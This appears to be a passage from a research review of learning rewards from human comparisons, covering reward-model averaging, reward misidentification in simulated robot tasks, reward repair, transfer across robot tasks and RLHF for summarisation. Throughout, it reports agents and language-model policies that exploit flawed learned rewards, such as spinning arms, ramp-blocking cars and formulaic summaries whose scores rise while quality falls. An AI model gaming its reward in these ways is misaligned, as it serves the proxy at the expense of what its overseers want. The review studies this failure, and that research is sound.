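Experiments with language models provide good evidence of how much shared errors limit averaging. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then made five reward models from each for every task. The 25 reward models for each task were almost equally accurate on familiar data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the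 same 16 answers, they gave different answers the highest score more than half the time.

Averaging five reward models worked better than using one, and worked best when the five came from different pretraining runs. But policies trained for factual accuracy still wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and chat assistants overused formulaic layouts. All the reward models had learned from the same kind of data, so they tended to overrate the same things.

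Later work agrees with this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy trained on the average of n reward models with no shared bias approaches the best attainable true reward as n grows, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the models share a bias, the policy converges on what the biased reward favours. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used several language models to judge answers to school mathematics problems. Combining the judges made the reward smoother, but under long training the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. These judges had not learned from human comparisons, so this is only indirect evidence about learned rewards. Averaging is still a sensible precaution for retraining because it reduces random errors about behaviour that nobody compared, as in the two rooms, but it does little about a mistake that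 the comparisons themselves encourage.

### Accurate rewards that train bad agents

Mistakes of this second kind can survive very large amounts of feedback. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, gave reward models 52,326 synthetic comparisons on each of three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. The clips came from an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in, so they ranged from hopeless to excellent. The researchers then trained new agents on the fixed rewards, with these results:

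| Task | Preference accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success of agents trained on the learned reward | Success of agents trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learning algorithm wasn't to blame, because the learned rewards scored these agents' behaviour above that of the successful agents.

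In the reaching task, the agent folded its arm and spun very fast. Joint speed was weakly correlated with reward in the training clips, and the reward model had learned this correlation. This hardly affects accuracy on ordinary clips, where speeds vary little, but an agent that spins much faster than any arm in the clips can get a huge predicted reward. In the feeding clips, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned that moving the spoon further in that direction was good, so the agent kept moving it towards the back of the patient's head.

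When Tien and colleagues removed joint speeds and other irrelevant inputs from the reaching task, performance improved drastically. In the scratching task, more comparisons or a larger network were not enough, and success rose sharply only when they gave the reward model an extra input indicating whether a proper scratch had occurred. Wrong answers also hurt performance, but they did not always lower preference accuracy. With two kinds of simulated human error, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect answers, while the agents did far worse.

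The reward models had also seen less varied behaviour than the number of comparisons suggests. There are exactly 52,326 ways to pair 324 recordings, so the comparisons probably came from about 324 runs. Doubling the number of runs roughly quadruples the number of pairs but only doubles the amount of behaviour shown. None of these recordings came from an agent trained on the learned reward, so no comparison showed the fast spinning. Online feedback might well have corrected the spinning. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on a large, fixed set of comparisons, but weaker evidence against RLHF as Christiano and colleagues practised it.

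A reward model can also learn the wrong feature without ruining the new agent. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, studied a small grid in which the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal block, placed at random in one of two corners. The agent covers the block when it arrives. The reward model appeared to have learned the shortcut of outputting 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if not. The researchers tested this with invented scenes. With the goal block deleted, the model output nearly 1, although the agent had reached nothing. With two goal blocks, it output nearly 0 when the agent reached one of them, because the other was still visible.

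Michaud and colleagues then changed the environment so that both corners always had a goal block. The reward model's outputs were now wrong, at about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 otherwise. But new agents trained on them did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one. They point out, though they did not test it, that the reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, since the agent would head for that object.

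Their Atari results were similar. In Seaquest, the reward model relied mainly on the score display. Without the display, its outputs became noisy, but new agents trained on it still averaged 540 points, compared with 934 for agents trained on the true reward. With the display, the averages were 712 and 1,746. In Breakout, where the reward model mostly tracked the ball, new agents scored 142 points, compared with 360 for agents trained on the true reward. These reward models had learned directly from the true reward at every step of an expert's play, which is far more informative than comparisons. Even with the display present, agents trained on them scored well under half as much as agents trained on the true reward, so the limits of comparisons can't explain all the failures in retraining.

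### Repairing a written reward

One way to rely less on the comparisons is to start with a hand-written reward and use feedback only to correct it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tried this on four simulated tasks with flawed hand-written rewards. In a traffic task, for example, the reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the self-driving cars learned to keep the highway fast by blocking the on-ramp. In a diabetes task, the reward favoured cheap treatment over the patient's health.

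The method repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward, which in the first round is the written one.
2. Record runs of this policy and of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations, and ask which run in each pair is better.
3. Fit a correction to all the comparisons so far and add it to the written reward.

Suppose the preferred run lets cars merge, but the written reward gives it 5 and gives 8 to a run that blocks the ramp. The correction, which is a neural network, can fix this ranking by raising the 5 or lowering the 8. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two penalties to the usual loss. One discourages changing the scores of pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. The other discourages changing the preferred run's score in the remaining pairs, so the correction mostly lowers the rejected run's score. Without these penalties,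 the method raised the score of whatever the reference policy did. In a grid world where the agent should water every tomato, the agent then copied the reference policy's route and ignored the other tomatoes.

Each round used 361 comparisons in each of the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 in the diabetes task and 6,241 in a task about pandemic lockdowns. A program labelled them using the true reward. After two rounds, policies trained on the repaired rewards were better than those from any rival method in every task except traffic, where one rival matched them. By then the tasks had used between 722 and 12,482 comparisons each, which is little feedback only relative to the rival methods. As in the robot experiments, many comparisons shared the same runs. The 361 comparisons in a tomato round came from 19 runs of each policy.

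Learning the reward from scratch was less steady, and extra comparisons sometimes made the policy worse. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato task, the learned reward gave points for standing on a tomato cell at any time, although the true reward counts only the first visit, so the agent stayed at one tomato. The same error occurred with the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained new policies on the finished rewards for traffic, diabetes and the pandemic, using three random seeds. In all three tasks the new policies came close to the best attainable true reward. This clearly improves on the failures in HalfCheetah, although the written rewards had already supplied much of the information. When the researchers started from a random network instead of a written reward, the method did not recover good behaviour in the tomato task. The method also did worse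 in that task with noisier answers, which the researchers produced by making the program behave as if every difference between runs were half as large.

They also trained the new policies for longer than they had trained any policy during the repair. Performance held steady in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but eventually deteriorated in the diabetes task. Each round of repair had dealt with the faults that a policy could find in a fixed amount of training, and further training probably exposed others. The researchers recommend retraining for the same number of steps as during the repair. This advice is practical, but the diabetes reward is still reliable only up to a certain amount of optimisation, and a more capable learning algorithm might reach that point sooner.

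Correcting a reward model's known faults can also leave others for a policy to exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a similar attempt with a language model on a clinical task. The researchers listed the ways a policy had exploited the reward model, built about 15,000 comparisons targeting them, and added these to the original 30,000. The retrained reward model was about as accurate on the test set as the old one. A policy trained on it improved at first, then got worse while its score kept rising. It mostly exploited faults other than the ones the researchers had corrected.

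## Robot tasks that reuse feedback from earlier tasks

The new agents in the retraining tests faced essentially the same task as the old ones. Transfer to a different task is harder because the learned reward must score behaviour that serves another goal. Most direct tests of this use robot arms, whose tasks share steps. Opening a drawer and closing a window both begin with moving the gripper to an object, so comparisons of drawer-opening attempts may help a reward model judge that step in the window task.

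Papers in this area usually emphasise how much feedback a method saves on the target task. The method also needs feedback on the source tasks, and some experiments used far more there than on the target task.

### A reward model that adapts in a few steps

*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) used meta-learning, which trains a model on many tasks so that it can learn another one quickly. The tasks came from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm opens drawers, closes windows, presses buttons and so on. The arm cannot observe where an object should end up, so it has to learn this from the reward.

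Ordinary pretraining would fit one reward model to the comparisons from all the source tasks at once. Suppose these include opening a window and closing it. The two sets of comparisons contradict each other, and the model may end up scoring open and closed windows about equally. Hejna and Sadigh used an algorithm called MAML, which instead searches for starting weights that a small adjustment can turn into a good model for any one of the tasks. It repeats three steps:

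1. Take the current starting weights ψ and the comparisons Dᵢ from source task i.
2. Make one gradient step on those comparisons. This gives the adjusted weights ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), where L is the usual cross-entropy loss and α is the size of the step.
3. Measure the loss of the adjusted weights on the same task, add up these losses over several tasks, and change ψ to lower the total.

The starting weights therefore don't have to score any task well themselves. They only have to be close to weights that do.

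On a new task, the policy and reward model train side by side, as in the work of Christiano and colleagues. Every few thousand steps, the program collects a few more comparisons. It then resets the reward model to ψ and trains it for up to 40 gradient steps on all the comparisons gathered so far for the new task. If the model still ranks fewer than 95% of them correctly, the program switches to ordinary training.

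The model goes back to ψ each time because MAML has prepared it only for small updates from that point. Hejna and Sadigh also tried a version that started at ψ and kept training as comparisons arrived. It generally did better than a model with no pretraining, but worse than the full method.

They pretrained on ten source tasks and tested on six others. The number of synthetic comparisons for each target task ranged from 200, for closing a window or a door, to 2,500, for sweeping an object into a hole. These were a twentieth of the amounts used with PEBBLE, an earlier algorithm that learns each task from scratch. With this feedback, the new method succeeded almost every time on nearly all the tasks. It eventually matched an agent trained on the true reward on every task except pressing a button. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the same number of comparisons. Halving the feedback made little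 difference to the new method on three of the tasks.

### The cost of the source tasks

Each of the ten source tasks came in 25 variations, with objects in different positions, and each variation had 6,000 synthetic comparisons. That makes 1.5 million comparisons before the first target task. On the six target tasks together, the method used 4,900 comparisons instead of 98,000, or about 15,500 fewer per task. At that rate, the method would need nearly 100 new tasks to save as many comparisons as the source tasks used.

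This matters less if the source comparisons take no human effort, as was the case here, because a program generated them from known rewards. The method best suits someone who has already solved several tasks with hand-written rewards and now wants to teach one whose reward is difficult to write. If only the old policies are available, Hejna and Sadigh suggest another easy source of comparisons, in which clips from the policy trained to open drawers can be labelled as better at opening drawers than clips from any other policy.

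The source comparisons also covered a wide range of behaviour. For each variation, the researchers recorded an expert policy for that task, experts working with the objects in other positions, experts at different tasks, and some random movement. This variety probably helped the reward model train new agents, but it also required a working policy for every source task.

In a separate test, a simulated cheetah had to run at 1.5 metres per second after training on ten other speeds from 0.25 to 2.75, with 40,000 comparisons for each. It needed only about 100 comparisons to learn the target speed, while PEBBLE had not come close after 1,000. Because the source tasks included speeds of 1.25 and 1.75, this tested generalisation between speeds it had already trained on. A target speed well above 2.75 would have been more informative.

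### People, a door and a real arm

PEBBLE uses up to 50,000 comparisons, which is too many for a person to make, but 100 are manageable. Hejna and Sadigh had one experienced user teach four tasks with between 36 and 100 comparisons each. The user could skip pairs that were too hard to judge. On two simple tasks that involved reaching an unknown position, the pretrained method got closer to the goal than PEBBLE. It also learned to close a window, which PEBBLE failed to do.

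Pretraining also made the comparisons easier to answer. Near the end of the window task, the pretrained method showed the user a closed window beside one still open, while PEBBLE showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. On the Meta-World tasks, the user skipped fewer pairs with the pretrained method and gave answers that matched the true reward more often. The earlier tasks had taught the reward model to favour touching objects, so the agent soon did things a person could judge. Four users later taught the reaching task with 48 comparisons each, and all four got better results with pretraining. Performance began to decline when a user's answers matched the true reward less than 75% of the time.

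Closing a door was the exception, as PEBBLE made real progress and the source tasks hindered the pretrained learner. The simplest way to close the door is to slam the arm into it. According to Hejna and Sadigh, the pretrained reward favoured grasping the handle first, which is harder to learn and unnecessary for success. They say pretraining constrained the learned reward too much. The benchmark checks only whether the door is closed, though a person who dislikes slammed doors might prefer the slower method. Pretraining also carries over learned behaviour from earlier tasks, and a hundred comparisons may be too few to undo behaviour that doesn't suit the new task. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better when the new task is very different from the old ones.

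They also trained policies in simulation with synthetic comparisons and ran them on a real Franka Panda arm. The arm had to reach a point or push a block to one, and only the learned reward indicated where the point was. The average distance left at the end was:

| Task | Pretrained method | PEBBLE | Distance that counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first goal | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm | 2.5 cm |
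| Reaching, second goal | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Pushing, first goal | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm | 5 cm |
| Pushing, second goal | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm | 5 cm |

Pretraining helped every time, but none of the averages met the researchers' own standard for success. Some of the error came from moving from simulation to a real robot, because the cameras located the block less accurately on one side of the table. The source and target tasks were also very similar, with the same arm and movement but a different goal position. Even so, pretraining used 450,000 synthetic comparisons for reaching and 320,000 for pushing.

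### Copying labels from one task to another

Hejna and Sadigh still needed some feedback on the target task. Liu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *PEARL*, tried to avoid collecting any by copying the answers from a source task. They started with four source clips, two from an expert policy and two from random movement. Four clips make six pairs, so the source task needed only six comparisons.

The copying works as follows:

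1. Measure how far apart the source clips are from one another, based on the recorded states and actions. Do the same for four unlabelled clips from the target task.
2. Match source clips to target clips so that the two sets of distances agree as closely as possible. Mathematicians call the mismatch that remains the Gromov–Wasserstein distance.
3. For each pair of target clips, find the matching pair of source clips and copy its label.

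A target clip can partly match more than one source clip. Suppose one target clip matches a good source clip with weight 0.8 and a bad one with weight 0.2, and a second target clip has the reverse weights. The pairing that matches the first target clip to the good source clip and the second to the bad one gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The opposite pairing gets 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the first target clip receives the "better" label. Because many copied labels are wrong, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model that outputs an uncertainty along with each reward, which makes it less sensitive to individual mistakes.

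They tested this on four Meta-World tasks with two different source tasks. The policies learned from recorded behaviour only, with no new attempts at the task:

| Target task | Correct labels, copied from Button Press | Correct labels, copied from Faucet Close | Success with copied labels (Button Press / Faucet Close) | Success with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window Open | 87% | 87% | 88% / 89% | 89% |
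| Door Close | 78% | 72% | 78% / 86% | 95% |
| Drawer Open | 77% | 77% | 84% / 91% | 97% |
| Sweep Into | 70% | 68% | 80% / 75% | 86% |

With two tasks from another benchmark, Robomimic, included, the copied labels were right 75% of the time. Policies trained on them succeeded in 78% of attempts, compared with 84% for policies trained in the standard way on true labels. Two details make this result less remarkable than the use of only six source comparisons suggests.

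The first is that, in the Meta-World experiments, Liu and colleagues took the recorded behaviour from PEBBLE agents that were learning the target task, using between 2,000 and 8,000 synthetic comparisons on that task. No target labels went into the new reward model, but target feedback had already shaped the behaviour that the new policy learned from, and some of that behaviour was presumably good. The copied labels mattered too, since a simpler way of copying them gave only 38% success on the same recordings. But someone with a new task would have no such recordings. The Robomimic tasks are a fairer test because their recordings came from people operating the arm. On these tasks, the copied labels were right only 63% and 70% of the time.

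Liu and colleagues measured how similar each pair of tasks was and found that labels were more accurate when the tasks were more similar. The correlation between accuracy and one measure of distance was −0.67, based on only ten pairs. In the table, accuracy varies widely between target tasks but hardly at all between the two source tasks. If similarity between source and target were the main influence on accuracy, changing the source should have made more difference.

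Alternatively, some target tasks may just be easier to label. The matching uses only distances between clips, so it can identify the good target clips only if good and bad clips are spread out differently, for example because expert clips resemble one another more than random ones do. Using 8 or 16 source clips instead of 4 didn't improve accuracy, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the source task may contribute little more than the pattern of distances that good clips have. For this method, tasks are "similar" if they share that pattern. Liu and colleagues report that performance gets worse with larger gaps between tasks, such as between simulated walking and running. The method also requires both tasks to use the same set of actions.

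### A shared representation of preferences

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, argue against matching raw states and actions between tasks, because these differ for reasons unrelated to quality. They trained a network to represent what the preferred clip in each pair does better. Graduate students and staff supplied 100 comparisons for each source task, or about 300 in total for the usual three source tasks.

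The network turns each clip into a list of numbers and subtracts one list from the other, which tends to cancel out what the clips share, including much about the task itself. A second network compresses the difference. It is trained to keep whatever predicts the person's choice and to make the differences from all the source tasks statistically similar.

On the target task, the agent starts with the reward model learned from the source tasks and collects its own experience. The program matches new pairs of clips to source pairs in the compressed space and copies the source pairs' labels, as in PEARL. It gives less weight to a label if the matching source pairs have conflicting labels, or if the target pair is unlike anything in the source tasks. The reward model keeps training on these labels, with no human feedback on the target task.

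Wang and colleagues tested this method on eight simulated tasks, five of them from Meta-World. The method beat PEARL and one that gets its labels from a vision-language model, and it matched or beat agents trained on the true reward. They attribute this last result to the head start from the source tasks, which the other agents didn't have. The result shows that the transferred reward is useful, but not that it is more accurate than the true one.

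The method also worked between different robots, with source tasks from Meta-World and target tasks from another simulator, or the reverse. Changing robots lowered its performance by 5 to 15 percentage points. PEARL's labels became far less accurate under the same change, because the numbers that describe a robot's state have different meanings for different robots.

Policies trained in simulation then ran on a real Kinova arm. The new method stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and completed a pick-and-place task in 6 of 10. PEARL succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at stacking and 1 of 10 at pick-and-place. Ten attempts per task give only rough success rates, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. The gap also suggests that PEARL's earlier results depended partly on having good recordings.

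Hejna and Sadigh's method did poorly in these tests, even with 100 human comparisons on the target task. Wang and colleagues explain that it was designed for around ten thousand source comparisons, but Hejna and Sadigh report using 1.5 million, 5,000 times as many as the 300 used here. The tests therefore show that their form of meta-learning needs a great deal of source data, but give little evidence of how well it works with that much data.

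The compressed space gives some idea of what carried over. Wang and colleagues found that moving in the "preferred" direction correlated most strongly with how much closer the gripper got to the object, then with how direct its path was, and then with how smoothly it moved. Nearly every Meta-World task begins with approaching an object, so a reward for doing this well is widely useful there, but it would be misleading on a task where the arm should keep its distance, such as working around a hot pan.

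The researchers assume that source and target tasks belong to a related family, such as robotic manipulation, in which people's preferences have a common structure. They consider transfer to tasks that depend on an entirely new quality an open problem. Even within a family, some target tasks were harder. Stacking cubes requires a precision that lifting and placing do not, and the gait for walking falls between standing and running. Giving less weight to unfamiliar pairs mattered most on these two tasks. With a single source task, the results were usually somewhat worse and, unlike in PEARL, depended on which task was used.

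### One reward model for many robots

A reward model trained on more source tasks is more likely to have been trained on one that resembles the next task. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used many more source tasks, with over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot as well as videos of people. Their model is a modified vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text. Given a video and an instruction such as "put the marker in the pen holder", it estimates how far the task has progressed at each frame, so a new task needs only a new instruction.

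Nobody compared the million recordings by hand. Liang and colleagues built the comparisons automatically in three ways:

- A successful recording is better than a failed one with the same instruction.
- A recording that matches the instruction is better than one of a different task.
- A recording played forwards is better than one that runs partly backwards, since this looks like a robot undoing its work.

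To test the model on unfamiliar material, they collected 976 recordings at three institutions. These showed six kinds of body, including human hands, and three of the six were absent from the training data. They mainly measured how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, on a scale from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. Robometer scored 0.64 and the best rival 0.50. If there were no ties, Robometer would have ranked 82% of pairs correctly and the rival 75%.

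The researchers also removed parts of the training to see which mattered. A model trained only to estimate progress in successful recordings tracked progress on the unfamiliar successes with a correlation of 0.93, but scored only 0.31 on ranking. Adding comparisons raised the ranking score to 0.54, and adding failed recordings raised it to 0.64. A reward model can therefore appear to generalise very well when it is tested only on successes. The ranking score is more relevant, because an agent fails often during training. A smaller network without the vision-language pretraining scored 0.01 with the same million recordings. The ability to recognise new tasks evidently came mostly from that pretraining on images and text, and the robot recordings in this study did not make up for its absence.

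Liang and colleagues then used the finished model, without further feedback, to supply the reward for training a real robot arm. The arm started with a general-purpose policy that succeeded in 20% of attempts at one task. After at most 45 minutes of reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 85%, compared with 55% when the rival model supplied the reward. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70%, but it did not improve with the rival model. The rival model often gave the full reward for picking up the wrong object.

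However, the policy was already fairly competent and trained for only 10,000 steps, so it had little opportunity to find behaviour that the reward model overrates. It is still unclear whether Robometer would remain reliable over millions of steps, as in the Atari experiments.

New feedback also remains valuable. On a separate collection of robot failures and corrections, Robometer scored 0.44 for ranking before training on any of them and 0.80 after training on about 11,000 recordings. The unmodified vision-language model scored only 0.10 after the same training. Robometer's earlier training on general recordings made the specific ones far more useful, much as Hejna and Sadigh's source tasks made a small number of comparisons more useful.

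For Robometer, tasks are similar if they can be described in a sentence and followed on camera. Liang and colleagues note that the model cannot detect contact forces or an unstable grip until the result becomes visible, and that it may miss rare kinds of failure. It might therefore be unable to assess a task such as tightening a screw just enough, even if the task looked exactly like the training videos.

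### New objects and the purpose behind them

Two objects can look alike but matter in different ways to the person giving the feedback. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. Next time, modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber are on the table. The scrubber looks most like a paintbrush and the toothbrush has the most similar name, but the robot should pack the clay.

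The method keeps the learned reward fixed and maps the new scene onto the old one. A language model compares the person's demonstrations with movements the person didn't choose and writes down the likely purpose, such as "pack art supplies". Given this purpose, it labels each new object as either equivalent to a familiar one or irrelevant. Here it treats the clay as a paintbrush, so the old reward applies. If the purpose had been to set aside painting supplies, the clay would have been irrelevant, so clay and a paintbrush can be similar for one person and different for another.

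Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tabletop tasks with new objects from a pool of more than 50. They measured how often the translated reward picked the better of two movements, as preference accuracy does. Their method did 20% better than the next best method on the two harder tasks, packing a bag and filling a drawer, and 7% better on the other two. The other methods judged similarity by appearance, by wording, or by asking the same language model without telling it the purpose. This last version missed many relevant objects, so stating the purpose clearly added something beyond the language model's general knowledge. On a real robot arm, the method correctly favoured packing the clay and storing a phone with the valuables.

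The reward in these experiments was a simple weighted sum learned from demonstrations, not comparisons, so the study is only indirect evidence about RLHF. It does address a problem that also affects comparisons, which is that a few choices fit many possible goals. A language model can guess the most plausible goal, but may state it too broadly or too narrowly. Amin and colleagues note that their method cannot yet detect when a guess is uncertain and ask the person. They also supplied the object names, which a real robot would have to work out from its camera.

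### Transferring the policy instead

The methods above mainly reuse what a reward model learned. *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead trains one policy on many tasks and uses comparisons only to find out which task the person wants. The policy takes a short code as an extra input, and each code makes it pursue a different goal.

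Ren and colleagues treat the search for the right code as a guessing game in which some of the answers may be wrong. The program starts with a pool of candidate codes and predicts how a person with the goal each code represents would answer a comparison. If every comparison split the pool in half and the person made no mistakes, ten answers would narrow 1,024 candidates to one. Since people do make mistakes, the program keeps the candidate whose predictions contradict the fewest answers, so one wrong answer doesn't eliminate the right code. They report that their method needs far fewer comparisons than rival methods and tolerates errors much better.

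Such a small number of comparisons can be enough because the person is only choosing among goals the policy can already pursue, not teaching it a new reward. If the person wants something other than those goals, the program still returns the nearest candidate. Ren and colleagues also assume that the tasks differ only in the reward, with the same robot, surroundings and physics. This is a narrower kind of similarity than in Meta-World, where a drawer and a window also move differently.

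*Personalised Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Task Pre-training* (Tarakli and Di Nuovo, 2025) continued to train the policy itself on the new task. The agent moved around a small grid and collected fruit. In pretraining, each task rewarded one kind of fruit and penalised the others. In the new task, a simulated user preferred a mixture of 60% strawberries, 30% apples and 10% blueberries, and gave points for each fruit picked in those proportions. The pretrained agent needed an eighth of the steps to reach the same level as an agent trained from scratch. Because the simulated user reacted to every step, the pretrained agent would also need about an eighth of the feedback.

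Before this feedback, the agent collected the three fruits equally. Afterwards it collected 51% strawberries, 27% apples and 21% blueberries, which was still about twice the share of blueberries the user wanted. The excess may be left over from pretraining, but the feedback also described the goal poorly. An agent that earns 0.1 points for every blueberry gains nothing by stopping at 10%, and if it had to choose between fruits, it would earn most by picking only strawberries. More feedback of this kind might not have brought the mixture closer to what the user wanted.

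The target task needed the same skills as the source tasks, finding fruit and picking it, but in different proportions. Tarakli and Di Nuovo leave conflicts between new and old tasks to future work, such as when a user wants the robot to ignore a fruit it has learned to collect.

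## Summaries of Reddit posts and of news articles

Summarising a forum post and summarising a news article take much the same skill, but the texts differ in style, subject and length. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected human comparisons of summaries only for posts from the discussion website Reddit, then tested the resulting models on news articles.

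### Comparing summaries of Reddit posts

Many Reddit posts end with the poster's own short summary, and Stiennon and colleagues used these as reference summaries. They kept about 123,000 posts whose summaries had 24 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words). Roughly two thirds of these posts were about relationships. They first trained language models to imitate the reference summaries, then ran the usual training loop in batches, with a KL penalty. Each batch compared summaries from the current policy, the starting policy and other sources, and they trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.

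By the end, the researchers had 64,832 comparisons. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the least accurate. Before seeing a post, labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have cleared up. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73%.

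People preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate reference summaries, the figure was 43%. A policy with 6.7 billion parameters did better than both, but the policies had also learned to write longer summaries. To correct for length, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from the source of each summary and the ratio of the lengths, then set the lengths equal. This lowered the scores by about 5 points, but people would still have preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries about 65% of the time.

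### The same policy on news

The news articles came from CNN and the Daily Mail. Stiennon and colleagues gave the Reddit policies no feedback on news and no news summaries to imitate. Labellers rated each summary from 1 to 7:

| Source of the news summaries | Average length in characters | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, 6.7 billion parameters | 142 | 4.60 |
| Same size, imitating Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
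| Same size, with feedback on Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 |
| Same size, imitating news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a larger model imitating news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

Feedback on Reddit summaries clearly helped on news, but imitating Reddit summaries did not. Length accounts for some of the 0.84-point difference between the two policies. An extra 100 characters went with a gain of 0.38 points for one and 0.87 for the other, so the 48-character difference in length would explain between 0.2 and 0.4 points. At similar lengths, the policy trained with feedback nearly matched T5. Stiennon and colleagues suggest that it would have scored higher with longer summaries, though it rarely wrote any as long as T5's.

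Copying the start of the article easily beat the reference summaries, so coming close to them is a modest achievement. The references were "highlights" from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers examined 20 cases where labellers strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article.

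The reward model also transferred well. On pairs of news summaries, the larger reward model agreed with a labeller 66.5% of the time, about as often as two labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). However, always choosing the longer summary would have matched a labeller 62.4% of the time. (The paper's main text gives 62.4% for the smaller reward model, but its full table gives that model 64.8%.) Comparing against the majority choice of at least three labellers is a better test because it removes some of the noise. The larger reward model matched the majority 80% of the time, and choosing the longer summary matched it only 57.5% of the time (with standard errors of 6 and 8 points), so the model had evidently learned much more than a preference for length.

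The larger reward model was somewhat biased toward longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version above the original less than two thirds of the time, whereas other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time. The model reliably detected when a summary had swapped the roles of the people involved, scoring the correct version higher 97% of the time.

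The reward model agreed with labellers least often on Reddit rather than on news, when comparing pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback policy. It matched a labeller on 62.3% of these pairs, compared with about 70% of pairs from the imitation models. Labellers also agreed with each other less on these pairs, only about 60% of the time, so the pairs were probably harder to tell apart. But these pairs matter most for further training, and the reward model had little left to learn from single labels on them.

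### More comparisons and more optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised preference accuracy on Reddit by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8. At these rates, doubling model size improves accuracy about as much as tripling the number of comparisons.

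More feedback made the reward model more accurate, but slowly. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons added about 3.3 percentage points. If the trend continued, another five points would take around 1.5 million comparisons in total. It may not continue, because the 6.7-billion-parameter model was already approaching the accuracy of a single person. The researchers did not measure how the amount of Reddit feedback affected accuracy on news.

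The researchers also tested how far a policy could optimise a reward model before its summaries got worse. They trained several policies against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, each with a different KL penalty. People liked the summaries more after light optimisation, but with stronger optimisation they liked them less even as the predicted reward kept rising. The most extreme policy, at a KL divergence of 250, wrote nearly every summary to the same formula: someone "stubbornly postponees" something, three question marks follow, and the summary ends by begging for help. These summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the post.

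This reward model was trained on about 47,000 comparisons, according to the paper's breakdown of the data. The policies in those comparisons had moved at most a KL divergence of 3.2 from their starting points.

### Whether feedback has to be online

Christiano and colleagues found that collecting all the feedback before training led to failures such as the endless rallies in Pong, and concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training. Stiennon and colleagues trained each policy on a frozen reward model and still got good summaries.

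Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, directly compared offline and online collection of human feedback, using a language model with 774 million parameters. In the offline version, labellers judged only text from the starting model. In the online version, they also judged text from the current policy, and the reward model was retrained 19 times during training. For each item of feedback, a labeller picked the best of four texts.

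The two versions did equally well with 5,000 items of feedback on two simple tasks, continuing a story cheerfully or with vivid description. On summaries, with 60,000 items, people preferred the online policy for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. This is only modest evidence for online feedback, because results varied a lot between runs. On Reddit, for example, people preferred the online policy with 60,000 items to one with 15,000 for 79% of posts, but to one with 30,000 for only 40%.

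The feedback was also poor. On Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with labellers less than half the time and with each other about 60% of the time. The online policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones by a large margin, so more of this feedback would have taught the policy to copy more reliably. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy.

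Ziegler and colleagues decided to collect future feedback in batches, mainly because the online system was hard to debug and, by the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. Stiennon and colleagues collected feedback in batches, but they also used larger models, better labels and a policy that had first imitated human summaries. They did not run an online version for comparison, so their success doesn't show that batches work as well as online feedback.

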